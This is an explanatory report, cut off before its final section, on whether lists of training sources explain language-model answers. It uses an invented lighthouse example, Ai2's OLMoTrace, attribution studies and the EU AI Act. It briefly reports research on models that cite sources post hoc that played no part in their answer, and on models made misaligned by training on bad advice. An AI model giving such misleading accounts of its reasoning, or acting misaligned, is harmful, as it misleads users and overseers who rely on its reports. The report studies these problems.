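# Does Attributing a Model's Answers to Its Training Sources Explain Them?

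## What attributing an answer to training sources means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large number of documents, such as web pages, books, forum threads and encyclopedia articles. Attribution is any statement or display that links one of the model's answers to particular sources. Training sources are the documents or datasets on which the developer trained the model. A display that links an answer to them is usually a list of links or excerpts beneath the answer.

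A publisher may want such a display to find out whether the model drew on the publisher's archive, while a reader may only want to know whether to believe the answer. Researchers disagree about what these displays do for the reader. Some think they explain why the model answered as it did, while others think they only make the answer look well sourced. A third view is that they help the reader check the answer but don't explain where it came from.

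In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two research communities use "attribution" for separate techniques. One looks for sources that support an answer, and the other looks for training documents that caused it.

### How a model learns a date

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (updated April 2025) gives a simple example of training, in which the model has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first its guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program compares the guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable. The program repeats this over millions of sentences.

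Training keeps no record of which document caused which adjustment. Later documents change many of the same numbers again, and the finished model consists of only the final values. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), says the parameters "do not link back to the training data by default".

In an invented example, someone asks a model what year the lighthouse at Harrow Ness opened, and the model answers 1887. Three hundred posts on a local-history forum and one encyclopedia article in the training data give this year. Suppose the model learned the date by training on the posts again and again. By the time it trained on the article, it already predicted 1887 with near certainty, so the article hardly changed its parameters.

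The forum half of this story fits what researchers have observed. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) fed facts to OLMo-7B, an open model, and tracked the probability it gave them. Each encounter raised the probability a little, and part of the gain faded before the next one. But we know the cause in the lighthouse case only because the case is invented. In a real case, three hundred posts against one article would not be enough to establish the cause. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for studying how models acquire knowledge, counted how often the two halves of a fact appeared together in successive stretches of training and found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets.

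Whether models also keep copies of their training text is disputed. OpenAI states that its models do not. *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, traces the controversy to memorisation and cites the New York Times lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reproduces the newspaper's articles nearly verbatim. The dispute matters less for attribution than it might seem, because a memorised passage does not include a record of the page it came from.

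A model's parametric memory is the information stored in its parameters during training. Many services also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A link to one of these documents is also an attribution, but not to a training source. The retrieved document has not changed the model's parameters, and an investigator can remove it from the prompt and ask again within seconds. The link alone does not prove that the model used the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "Berlin" from parametric memory when asked for the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalisation, because the cited page played no part in producing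 the answer. The page may still support the answer, as it does here, or it may not, for example if it is only about Berlin's night-life.

Attributions also differ in how specific they are. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) separates attribution of a single output, such as tracing a claim to its source document, from attribution at the level of whole datasets, such as finding that a model became better at a task after training on a certain collection. In the Harrow Ness example, it is true that the model learned the date from the forum, but attributing the date to post 212 is nearly uninformative, because without that post the model would have learned the same date from the other 299.

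### Influence, support, match and self-named sources

Worledge and colleagues call an attribution contributive if it names what caused the answer and corroborative if it names what backs the answer up.

The contributive kind rests on influence: how much a training document changed the model's answer, compared with training without it. That comparison is a counterfactual test, in which someone removes or changes a source and observes whether the answer changes. One way to score it uses the model's loss on the answer, a number that grows as the model gives the answer less probability:

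influence of a source = loss after training without the source − loss after training with it

Suppose the fully trained model gives "1887" a probability of 0.90. Trained without the encyclopedia article, it gives 0.89, and trained without the forum, it gives 0.05. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the article's influence is about 0.01 and the forum's is about 2.9.

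However, loss can change without the meaning of the answer changing, so Worledge and colleagues proposed a second score based on what the retrained model writes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source leads the model to write "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer does not imply the original claim. If the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the claim is the same in other units. They knew of no one who had yet built such a score for language models.

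Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support an answer, meaning that they state or imply what it says, whether or not the model learned it from them. The encyclopedia article and all of the posts support 1887. This support doesn't depend on the model, so the article would equally support the same answer from a different model trained on different data. For this reason, Worledge and colleagues hold that checking an output against outside sources "does little to explain why the model generated such an output".

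A match is weaker. It means only that a document shares wording with the answer or has a similar internal representation, the string of numbers a model turns a text into. For example, a festival leaflet that borrows the encyclopedia's description of the lighthouse but leaves out the year would match the answer without supporting it.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether search methods can find the documents that support a model's answer among others that only resemble them. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist and trained nine models on them. For each article, they added "anti-documents" that keep the topic and much of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer test questions. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a supporting document among its top ten candidates for 37.3 per cent of answers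 on average. A ranking model that they trained to reject anti-documents and other wrong candidates reached 52.2 per cent. Both figures measure how often a method found a document that supports the answer, but they do not show which version of an article the model learned the fact from, because the nine models were trained on paraphrases as well as the originals.

In practice, the passages that influence an answer can also differ from those that support it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of searching a model's training data. The paper uses "attribution" only for what this report calls support. An old keyword method was better at finding passages that state a fact. The paper's own method, which uses the adjustments each passage would make to the model's parameters, was better at finding passages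 that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them once more. Some of those influential passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced common names or types of relation. The gap narrowed as models grew, and its size in today's largest models remains unclear.

The choice of method therefore changes the list a reader sees. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran twelve methods on seven small and medium-sized models and tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Chance would give 50 per cent accuracy. Within a family of methods, accuracy was often above 75 per cent. Between families, only the pairing of word overlap with closeness of meaning exceeded 65 per cent, and both of those are kinds of match. Methods that estimate influence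 agreed poorly with either, so a list of matching documents cannot substitute for a list of influential ones.

A self-named source is one that the model names as the origin of its answer, as in "according to the encyclopedia, 1887". The model produces this phrase the same way it produces the rest of the answer, by predicting likely words. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know, and traces their unreliable citations to standard training, which takes no account of attribution. A self-named source may still support the answer, and may even be the document from which the model learned it, but ordinary training is not designed to make either likely.

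### Faithful and plausible attributions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the other distinction on which the debate depends. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Carried over to sources, an attribution is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. Five displays could appear beneath "1887":

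| What the display shows | What it gets right | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum, as a dataset | Influence and support | Yes | Probably not very |
| One of the three hundred posts | Support, and a sliver of influence | In small part | Probably not very |
| The encyclopedia article | Support | No | Very |
| The festival leaflet | Match | No | At a glance |
| "According to the encyclopedia", in the model's own words | Support | No | Very |

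In this example, the plausibility of each display depends on source reputation, meaning how authoritative people generally consider the source, and the ranking by plausibility is almost the reverse of the ranking by faithfulness. That reversal is specific to this example. If the model had learned the date from the encyclopedia, the display linking to the encyclopedia would have been both faithful and convincing, and a reader would have seen exactly the same link.

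Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from such cases that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They say an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's forecast of reoffending and believes the reasons displayed with it. Because every explanation simplifies, they do not ask for perfect faithfulness. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and establish where a method is faithful enough to use. The second row of the table depends on treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

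### Who can check an attribution

Checking support requires only the document. A reader who doubts 1887 can look it up in the encyclopedia. Checking a match against training data requires a way to search those data, as OLMoTrace does when it displays training documents that share exact wording with an answer. Measuring influence requires the training data, the model's parameters, and either the means to retrain the model or an approximation such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving a document out. Worledge and colleagues consider retraining a large model from scratch too expensive to be practical.

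Most outsiders do not even have the training data. OpenAI's page names three broad categories of information: what is publicly available on the internet, what it obtains through partners, and what users, trainers and researchers provide. A reader could not tell from this whether the Harrow Ness forum was included. Hohensinner and colleagues report that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret. They conclude that researchers can investigate where a model holds a piece of knowledge, and which source it came from, only when both parameters and sources are fully disclosed. Wührl and colleagues, who call attribution "still largely unsolved", note that commercial services do not disclose their training data but that several non-profit projects do. Outside researchers can do this work on models of that second kind.

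An outsider without access to the training data can try to infer what it contains. A publisher might give the model the opening of an article and see whether it supplies the rest. If it does, the model probably met the text in training, though perhaps as a quotation on another site. The test doesn't show whether the article influenced any particular answer. So when a closed service displays "sources from our training data", users can check whether the sources support the answer, but they have to trust the company's claim that those sources produced it.

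### Confidence and justified confidence

A display can help readers without being faithful to how the model produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the system at the right moments and perform better, even though the highlights are completely unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues come close to the opposite view, writing that citations must be faithful to the underlying process if they are to enable justified rather than misplaced trust.

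The two positions differ in what the reader is asked to trust, which may be that 1887 is the right year or that the model got the year from the encyclopedia. Only a faithful attribution can justify believing that the year came from the encyclopedia, but any display that tends to look better when the answer is right, faithful or not, can support the belief that the year is correct.

Readers' confidence in a model's answers is justified when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose readers start out 60 per cent confident in each of a hundred answers, half of them false. If a display of sources raises their confidence to 80 per cent on all hundred, it has persuaded them without helping them tell true answers from false ones. If it raises their confidence to 80 per cent on the true answers and lowers it to 40 per cent on the false ones, their confidence has become better founded,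 even if the display leaves much about the model unexplained. The test of a display of training sources is therefore whether it raises readers' confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones.

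## The case that attribution makes a model more transparent

The strongest case for attribution as explanation does not depend on what readers come to believe. It is an argument about the model:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data.
2. Finding the data responsible for a behaviour therefore shows why the model behaves that way.
3. Developers can act on what they find, and can test it by changing the data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

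People who build attribution tools use similar terms. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models with their training data, released one such tool, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OLMoTrace* that as models enter higher-stakes use, it is "critical to understand why they generate certain responses". Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said the tool converts "a black box to a glass box", according to GeekWire.

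Hardly anyone disputes that a model's behaviour comes from its training data in a loose sense, since training sets the parameters and the parameters determine the output. But the prompt also shapes every answer, and what a model learns from a document depends on what it has already learned. The model learned almost nothing from the encyclopedia article on Harrow Ness because it had already learned the material from forum posts. A claim that certain data produced a behaviour therefore applies to one model and one course of training.

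The claim that training data explain a model's answers is more open to dispute. It is most convincing when an answer is wrong. "Some documents just contain wrong things," Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher on OLMoTrace, told GeekWire. If a model gives a false date and its training data contain the same false date, a reader who knows nothing about neural networks can follow the explanation.

The inference is shakier when the answer is correct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had described how one of its models internally adds 36 and 59. Ai2's researchers then found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in their own training data, and GeekWire took this to mean that the model had possibly just repeated an answer. But a model trained on a sum can still calculate it, using a method learned from thousands of other sums. To tell whether the model repeated the answer or calculated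 it, researchers would have to retrain it without that sum or test it on sums that appear nowhere in the data. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, was careful about claiming causation: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

The argument's strength comes mostly from the fact that a counterfactual test can check an explanation that names training data. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, and such a test means nobody has to rely on that.

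### The false knowledge cutoff

Ai2 tried something close to this on its own models. Its 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, as August 2023. Liu (2025) explains in *Going beyond open data* that the developers knew this was false because the text they had used for pre-training ended in December 2022.

A model first learns from web pages and other documents in a long phase called pre-training. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of example requests and answers to teach the model to behave as an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter model that came next, Liu and colleagues counted about 3.1 billion pre-training documents and 1.7 million post-training ones. The false date might have come from either set, or the model might have generated it without drawing on any particular document.

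The team ran OLMoTrace on the answer and found matches in the post-training examples. Liu writes that without the tool "we would have no way to tell why" the model had given false information, and concludes that the model "may have learned" the date from those examples.

The developers then cleaned the post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter model. According to Ai2's announcement of that model, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), they filtered out examples that mentioned a date cutoff, both in the set that the model learns to imitate and among the preferred answers in the set that teaches it to favour one answer over another. Ai2 attributes the mentions to its process for generating synthetic data, which is written by a language model. August 2023 may have been the date that model gave as its own cutoff.

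By tracing the date, the developers learned where to intervene. If they had blamed the web pages, they might have searched billions of documents and left the likely cause in place. But the episode is incomplete as a counterfactual test, because Ai2 does not report in either of its accounts what the new model answers when a user asks for its cutoff. Even a correct answer would not show that the filter was responsible, because the new model is also larger and was trained on more text. A cleaner test would repeat the post-training of the 13-billion-parameter model without the offending examples and change nothing else. Ai2 says the phases before post-training use over 90 per cent of the training budget, so this would cost far less than training a new model.

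Ai2's documents also give different dates for the true cutoff. Liu gives December 2022 for the pre-training data, while Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0325 32B*, gives December 2023 for a model trained on the same pre-training collection. August 2023 falls between the two, so it is wrong either way.

The case suits the method unusually well because the false claim is a distinctive phrase, and the behaviour to explain is little more than that phrase. In the lighthouse example, a search for matching text could return three hundred posts and an encyclopedia article without showing which of them the model learned the date from.

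### Explaining abilities and tendencies

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious version of the argument. They argue that developers should use attribution to decide what goes into pre-training, and that its "distinctive utility is explanation". Developers can already select documents with less computation, for example by using small classifiers that rate the quality of a page. A ranking of documents by influence is useful only for the training run it was computed for. But if attribution shows which property of the documents helped, such as their content or structure, developers can look for that property in new data without computing influence again.

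Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments because they argue that no single training run could settle what should count as evidence. Their worked example is *IF-Guide* (2025), an experiment on toxic language by Coalson, Bae and colleagues. Coalson's team trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then used influence functions to score each document's contribution to toxic output. Removing the top-scoring tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33 per cent, but also worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 21 per cent.

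The document scores had mixed together common words that toxic and harmless texts share, odd single tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. After separating these, the researchers penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, which made up about 2 per cent of all tokens. Toxicity on new prompts fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, and the models stayed about as fluent as before.

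This is better evidence for the argument than the knowledge-cutoff case, because the researchers measured the result and acting on a more precise explanation worked where acting on the raw scores had failed. Matlin and colleagues are careful about how far the result generalizes. The larger models trained on the same text the researchers had picked the tokens from, so the experiment leaves open whether the property would help with different text. It also leaves open whether a classifier that needs little compute would do as well, once developers account for the compute needed to calculate influence.

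Matlin and Chakraborty had earlier run their own test, on a model's social reasoning ability. According to Ai2, they made Olmo 3, one of its later models, "unlearn" the documents that most influenced this ability. Unlearning is further training meant to suppress what certain documents taught. The documents came from the literature category of the training data, the category most closely tied to social reasoning. The model's score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell further than when they made it unlearn random documents from the same category.

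The comparison with random documents makes it hard to dismiss the result as general damage to the model. But Matlin and colleagues (2026) call unlearning "an imperfect proxy" for changing the training data, because suppressed behaviour can return and unlearning can damage related knowledge. They would use it only to screen candidates, and would retrain to decide between them.

They also describe what each kind of evidence leaves open. An influence estimate can indicate which data contributed, but only for a stated behaviour and comparison. Reading those documents can suggest what they have in common, but the pattern that makes sense to a person may not be the one the model depended on. Changing the data can show that the change helped, but the explanation behind it may still be wrong. By this standard, Ai2 had a sensible reading of some matching documents and a change to the data, but no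 influence estimate or reported result.

Matlin and colleagues also say that their position would be refuted if selection rules derived from attribution did not outperform rules requiring less computation, when both are tested on new text with the same total computation. This tests usefulness, but an explanation could be true and still be less useful than a classifier that requires little computation. The explanation would also cover an ability or a tendency across many answers, so it would help a developer more than someone asking why the model said 1887.

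### What creators and readers need

Many people want attribution for reasons that have little to do with understanding the model. Wührl and colleagues list credit for creators, protection of users from unknowing plagiarism, and a way to check whether sources are trustworthy. They distinguish attribution by similarity, by causal influence, and by whether a developer used the data at all. Few of the goals require influence:

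| Goal | What is enough | Is influence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging creators publicly | A list of the works or datasets used | No |
| Paying creators | A list or a match, if the parties agree | Only if payment depends on each work's effect on the model |
| Avoiding plagiarism | A match with an earlier work | No |
| Checking an answer | Support from a source that the reader can judge | No |

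A creator may be content with acknowledgement even if their work had no measurable effect on any answer. Payment doesn't have to depend on influence either. Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that sends an author a tiny payment whenever it suggests something close to a rare element of the author's work. Paying by influence is much harder. One proposal uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of the data contributes, but a developer would have to retrain the model repeatedly to compute them. A real agreement between ProRata and Danish news publishers avoids this problem because ProRata's service uses retrieval-augmented generation and credits the articles it retrieves.

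A user worried about plagiarism would want to know whether the model's text resembles an earlier work, even one the model never trained on. The kind of resemblance that matters depends on the trade, so programmers may care about a similar algorithm and novelists about a similar story arc. Wührl and colleagues know of only one system that shows users similar passages from a model's training data, and it finds only identical wording.

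Their advice on ordering a long list of sources reflects the same goals. They would leave out common knowledge, put the oldest source first so that nobody gains by making copies, favour documents that share more context with the answer, and choose at random if too many remain. None of these rules depends on how much a source influenced the answer. If the encyclopedia article on Harrow Ness is older than the forum posts, it would come first. The list would credit the encyclopedia fairly and be convenient for the reader, but it would misidentify where the model learned the date.

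### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires transparency about training data, but at a much coarser level than single answers. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Both passages appear in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which tells providers what to include in the summary.

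The summary covers every phase from pre-training to post-training. A provider must name large public datasets, describe its other sources, and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of text it collected from them. Smaller companies list fewer. Providers do not have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources, and the mandatory sections leave out retrieved documents. A reader might find the encyclopedia's domain but not the Harrow Ness forum's, because a small local site could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent. Even if both appeared, the summary would not connect either to the date 1887.

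This level of detail follows from the Commission's stated aims, which are to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, let companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, and support research and competition. These aims do not include explaining individual answers. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

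The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Other transparency rules took effect the same day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They require companies to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, and to label AI-generated images, video and audio.

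Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, to reach a decision that significantly affects them. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). A bank could meet this duty without naming any training documents. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Xinhua reported that an amending law has since postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. This may also delay Article 86 in practice, because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk.

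None of these duties requires a provider to attribute individual answers to training sources. Someone who asks a chatbot when a lighthouse opened also has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the answer is not a decision about that person.

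## The case that attribution only tells a plausible story

Sceptics doubt that a list of sources beneath an answer explains how the model arrived at that answer. They can still accept that a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and even that Ai2's developers cleaned the right examples. They make four separate arguments, which do not all count against the same kinds of attribution.

### Agreement is not evidence of origin

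Suppose a model has already answered 1887, and a search tool then looks for documents to display beneath the answer. The argument runs:

1. The tool selects documents because they agree with the answer.
2. It would therefore find an agreeing document wherever the model had learned the date.
3. So the agreement is no evidence of where the model learned it.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis, makes the last step exact:

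odds that the encyclopedia was the source, after seeing the display = odds before × (chance of the display if it was the source ÷ chance of the display if it was not)

The tool would display the encyclopedia article in either case, so both chances are close to 1 and the odds do not change. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the general principle that if incompatible explanations imply the same observations, those observations cannot establish which one is true, and more observations of the same kind do not help. Ten agreeing pages are therefore no better evidence of an answer's origin than one. The model that answered "Berlin" from memory and then cited a web page that agreed is an example. Researchers have measured how common such citations are.

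The argument is sound, but it applies only to agreement, and investigators can look for other evidence. They can also use invented facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on fictitious facts, which a model can only have learned from the documents that state them, so agreement does establish origin. Sources are rarely this clear in real training data, and on the same benchmark, methods perform worse when documents repeat a fact or when distracting documents surround it. The Harrow Ness date is hard to attribute because it has 301 possible sources.

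The other option is a counterfactual test. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and training made the rewarded ones more likely. Some answers containing QZXBT earned a bonus, so Nautiyal knew which ones had reinforced the habit. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without those answers cut the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random didn't change the share.

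That test gives evidence of where an answer came from, whether or not any document looks right. But it requires retraining the model, and the displays that users see beneath a chatbot's answer don't include such a test.

### Ordinary training does not ask for explanations

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training does not reward what a faithful explanation needs, such as internal parts that correspond to ideas a person could name, or statements about the model's reasoning that match its computation. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters only to predict text. Methods that researchers apply afterwards assume that these structures exist, and may return a neat result even when they are absent. The argument also applies to self-named sources, because they are statements that a model makes about itself. Madsen,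 Ismail and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds models designed to be interpretable, so they have a commercial interest in the paper's conclusions.

Methods sometimes find things that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard statistics of the time picked out parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with its parameters set at random. A simple classifier given the model's internal states on 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive, even though this BERT had learned nothing.

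The paper's examples concern methods that look inside a finished model. Nautiyal found a similar problem with methods that look for influential training data. These methods had to identify the training steps that contained the rewarded answers, and they scored about four to five times better than chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their adjustments to the model, with no information about QZXBT, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. This happened because the training procedure adjusts the model only where competing answers to a prompt earn different rewards, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning, which was easy to mistake for detecting what had taught it the nonsense word.

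However, influence is unlike the hidden structures that Madsen and colleagues have in mind. The question of whether a model would still answer 1887 after training without the forum has an answer, even though nobody trained the model to reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the more general point that once researchers have fixed what they want to explain, what counts as an explanation and how to measure its error, finding the best explanation is an objective problem.

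Madsen and colleagues define a faithful attribution as one that predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model, provided that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Blanking out a word in the prompt can fail this condition if the model has never seen a blank. Retraining without a document avoids this problem because it produces an ordinary trained model. The difficulty with influence is therefore the amount of computation needed to measure it. Guide Labs does not claim to have overcome this difficulty. Its model, Steerling-8B, retrieves similar training text, but the company does not claim that this text influenced the answer.

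Estimates that need less compute can also pick up real effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied models that become misaligned after training on bad advice. Training on examples with high estimated influence led to more misalignment, and training on those with low estimated influence led to less. But the researchers could not work out what made the influential examples influential. They scored how wrong and how assertive the advice was, and these scores correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by them worked less well than selecting by estimated influence.

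### Explanations multiply

Two developers could train the same kind of model on the same documents in a different order, and both models could answer 1887 and do equally well on every test. One might have been trained on the encyclopedia article early and learned a good deal from it, while the other had already learned the date from the forum before it reached the article. The correct explanation would differ between the two models, and neither the answer nor the test scores would show which one applies. From either explanation, a reader would learn as much about the order in which the documents happened to appear as about the answer.

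Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), called this explanatory multiplicity and measured it on models that predict credit and insurance risk. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They compared which facts about an applicant contributed most to the predicted risk. Depending on the dataset and the version of the method, two models disagreed about the top three facts, or about whether those facts raised or lowered the risk, for 36 to 72 per cent of applicants on average. It was rarer for one of the top five facts to switch from raising the risk to lowering it. The chance of this was at most about 20 per cent among these models, but between 20 and 63 per cent among well-performing models of varied designs.

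In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, on the same model and input and got substantially different explanations.

Both studies explain predictions by features of the input, such as a missed payment, rather than by training documents. But estimates of training examples' influence are also unstable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared influence scores between models that differed only in their starting parameters, the order of their data or the number of examples per adjustment. It warned that if scores are highly sensitive to the starting parameters, removing the top-scoring examples may not change a retrained model. *f-INE* (2025) still found scores inconsistent across random seeds.

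#### Twelve methods, one model

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth published the most direct test of whether different methods name the same documents. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. That gave them 35 models. For each, they compared twelve methods on 1,000 documents. The methods belong to four families, according to the information they use:

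- gradients, meaning the adjustments that a document would make to the model's parameters
- the model's internal states as it reads a document
- closeness of meaning, as a separate model measures it
- word overlap

They predicted which of two documents a method would rank higher, and also compared the methods' complete rankings of the documents. Agreement was only moderate between methods in the same family and low between families. Rankings by gradients had almost no correlation with rankings by closeness of meaning. The pattern was much the same for every model.

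They also read the top five documents that four of the methods returned, using an Olmo 3 model. For each dataset, they picked the case where two methods overlapped most. Even in these cases, a gradient method and a keyword search shared only one or two of their five documents. The gradient method shared two to four with a method based on closeness of meaning.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit this by choosing whichever method "aligns with their desired claims of data influence", even after other methods had given negative results. For example, a publisher seeking payment could cite a method that ranks its archive highly, and the developer could cite another that does not. Both could truthfully say they used an established attribution method.

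The study measured agreement, not correctness, so one family could be right and the others wrong. It also covered only fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, using a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. Agreement might be higher or lower for pre-training.

#### How much disagreement matters

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Word overlap finds matches and gradients estimate influence, so the two need not produce the same list. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, notes that two methods can each give reproducible results and still disagree because they define influence differently. It also found that results became slightly more reproducible when researchers added up the scores for each kind of training data, with the stability of one influence method rising from 0.85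 to 0.91. Attributing an answer to "the forum" may likewise be more dependable than attributing it to "post 212".

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods that rank documents differently overall may still agree on which of two documents matters more, which could explain why the methods often perform similarly in practical tasks. Their results support this only weakly for methods from different families, which usually agreed more often than chance, but not by much.

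Brunet and colleagues themselves raise a different reply to disagreement between models: an accurate explanation ought to change when the model changes. If two models learned the date from different documents, identical attributions would be wrong for at least one of them. A user is asking about a single model, but *MAGIC* (2025) points out that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. It proposes holding the random elements of training fixed, so that only a change in the data can change the output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead predict how the data affect the whole range of outputs that repeated training could produce. Either approach gives a definite answer, as long as whoever displays the attribution states which question it answers.

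A third approach is to combine several models into one. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that explanations of combined models agree more closely, but this approach replaces the model that needed explaining.

These replies address disagreements that reflect real differences between questions or models, but not a method that gives inconsistent results for the same model. When Nautiyal had one trained model write a fresh batch of answers, a method's score for distinguishing answers that contained the nonsense word from those that didn't fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Only the first batch would have supported a claim that the method worked.

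### Readers reward what looks sensible

The last argument is that attributions are selected for how convincing they look. Readers cannot see how a model computed its answer, so they judge an attribution by whether the document looks like a plausible source. A company that wants people to use its product will keep the displays that readers find convincing. Researchers face a milder form of this pressure when they decide whether a method's output looks like a finding or like noise. If faithful attributions tend to look odd, this process will discard them.

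When Schoenegger and Roth read the documents that each method had ranked highest, those from the gradient method often had no obvious connection with the text in question. In one coding case, none of the gradient method's five examples seemed related in meaning, whereas four of the five that a separate model had chosen for closeness of meaning were relevant to the problem. The gradient method also grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers repeatedly train models to do both, so the grouping may reflect how the model learned them, but a reader would probably take it for a mistake.

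Either a faithful method or a bad one could produce an odd-looking list of sources. A sensible-looking list doesn't guarantee that the method is faithful either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a prediction, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's parameters.

The obvious remedy is for researchers to test faithfulness themselves instead of relying on readers to judge it. They can test methods by removing data and retraining, or by comparing them with a control such as Nautiyal's, and then let readers choose among the displays that pass. This would work, but the developer has to pay for tests whose results users cannot see in the display.

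Someone who only wants to check the date can reasonably judge a document by its content, so the argument weakens the case for attribution as an explanation far more than as a means of checking. It takes experiments on readers to show how strongly displays sway them in practice, and several have been done.

### The questions of fact that divide the views

Some of the dispute is about what deserves the name "explanation". Most of the rest depends on five questions that experiments can address:

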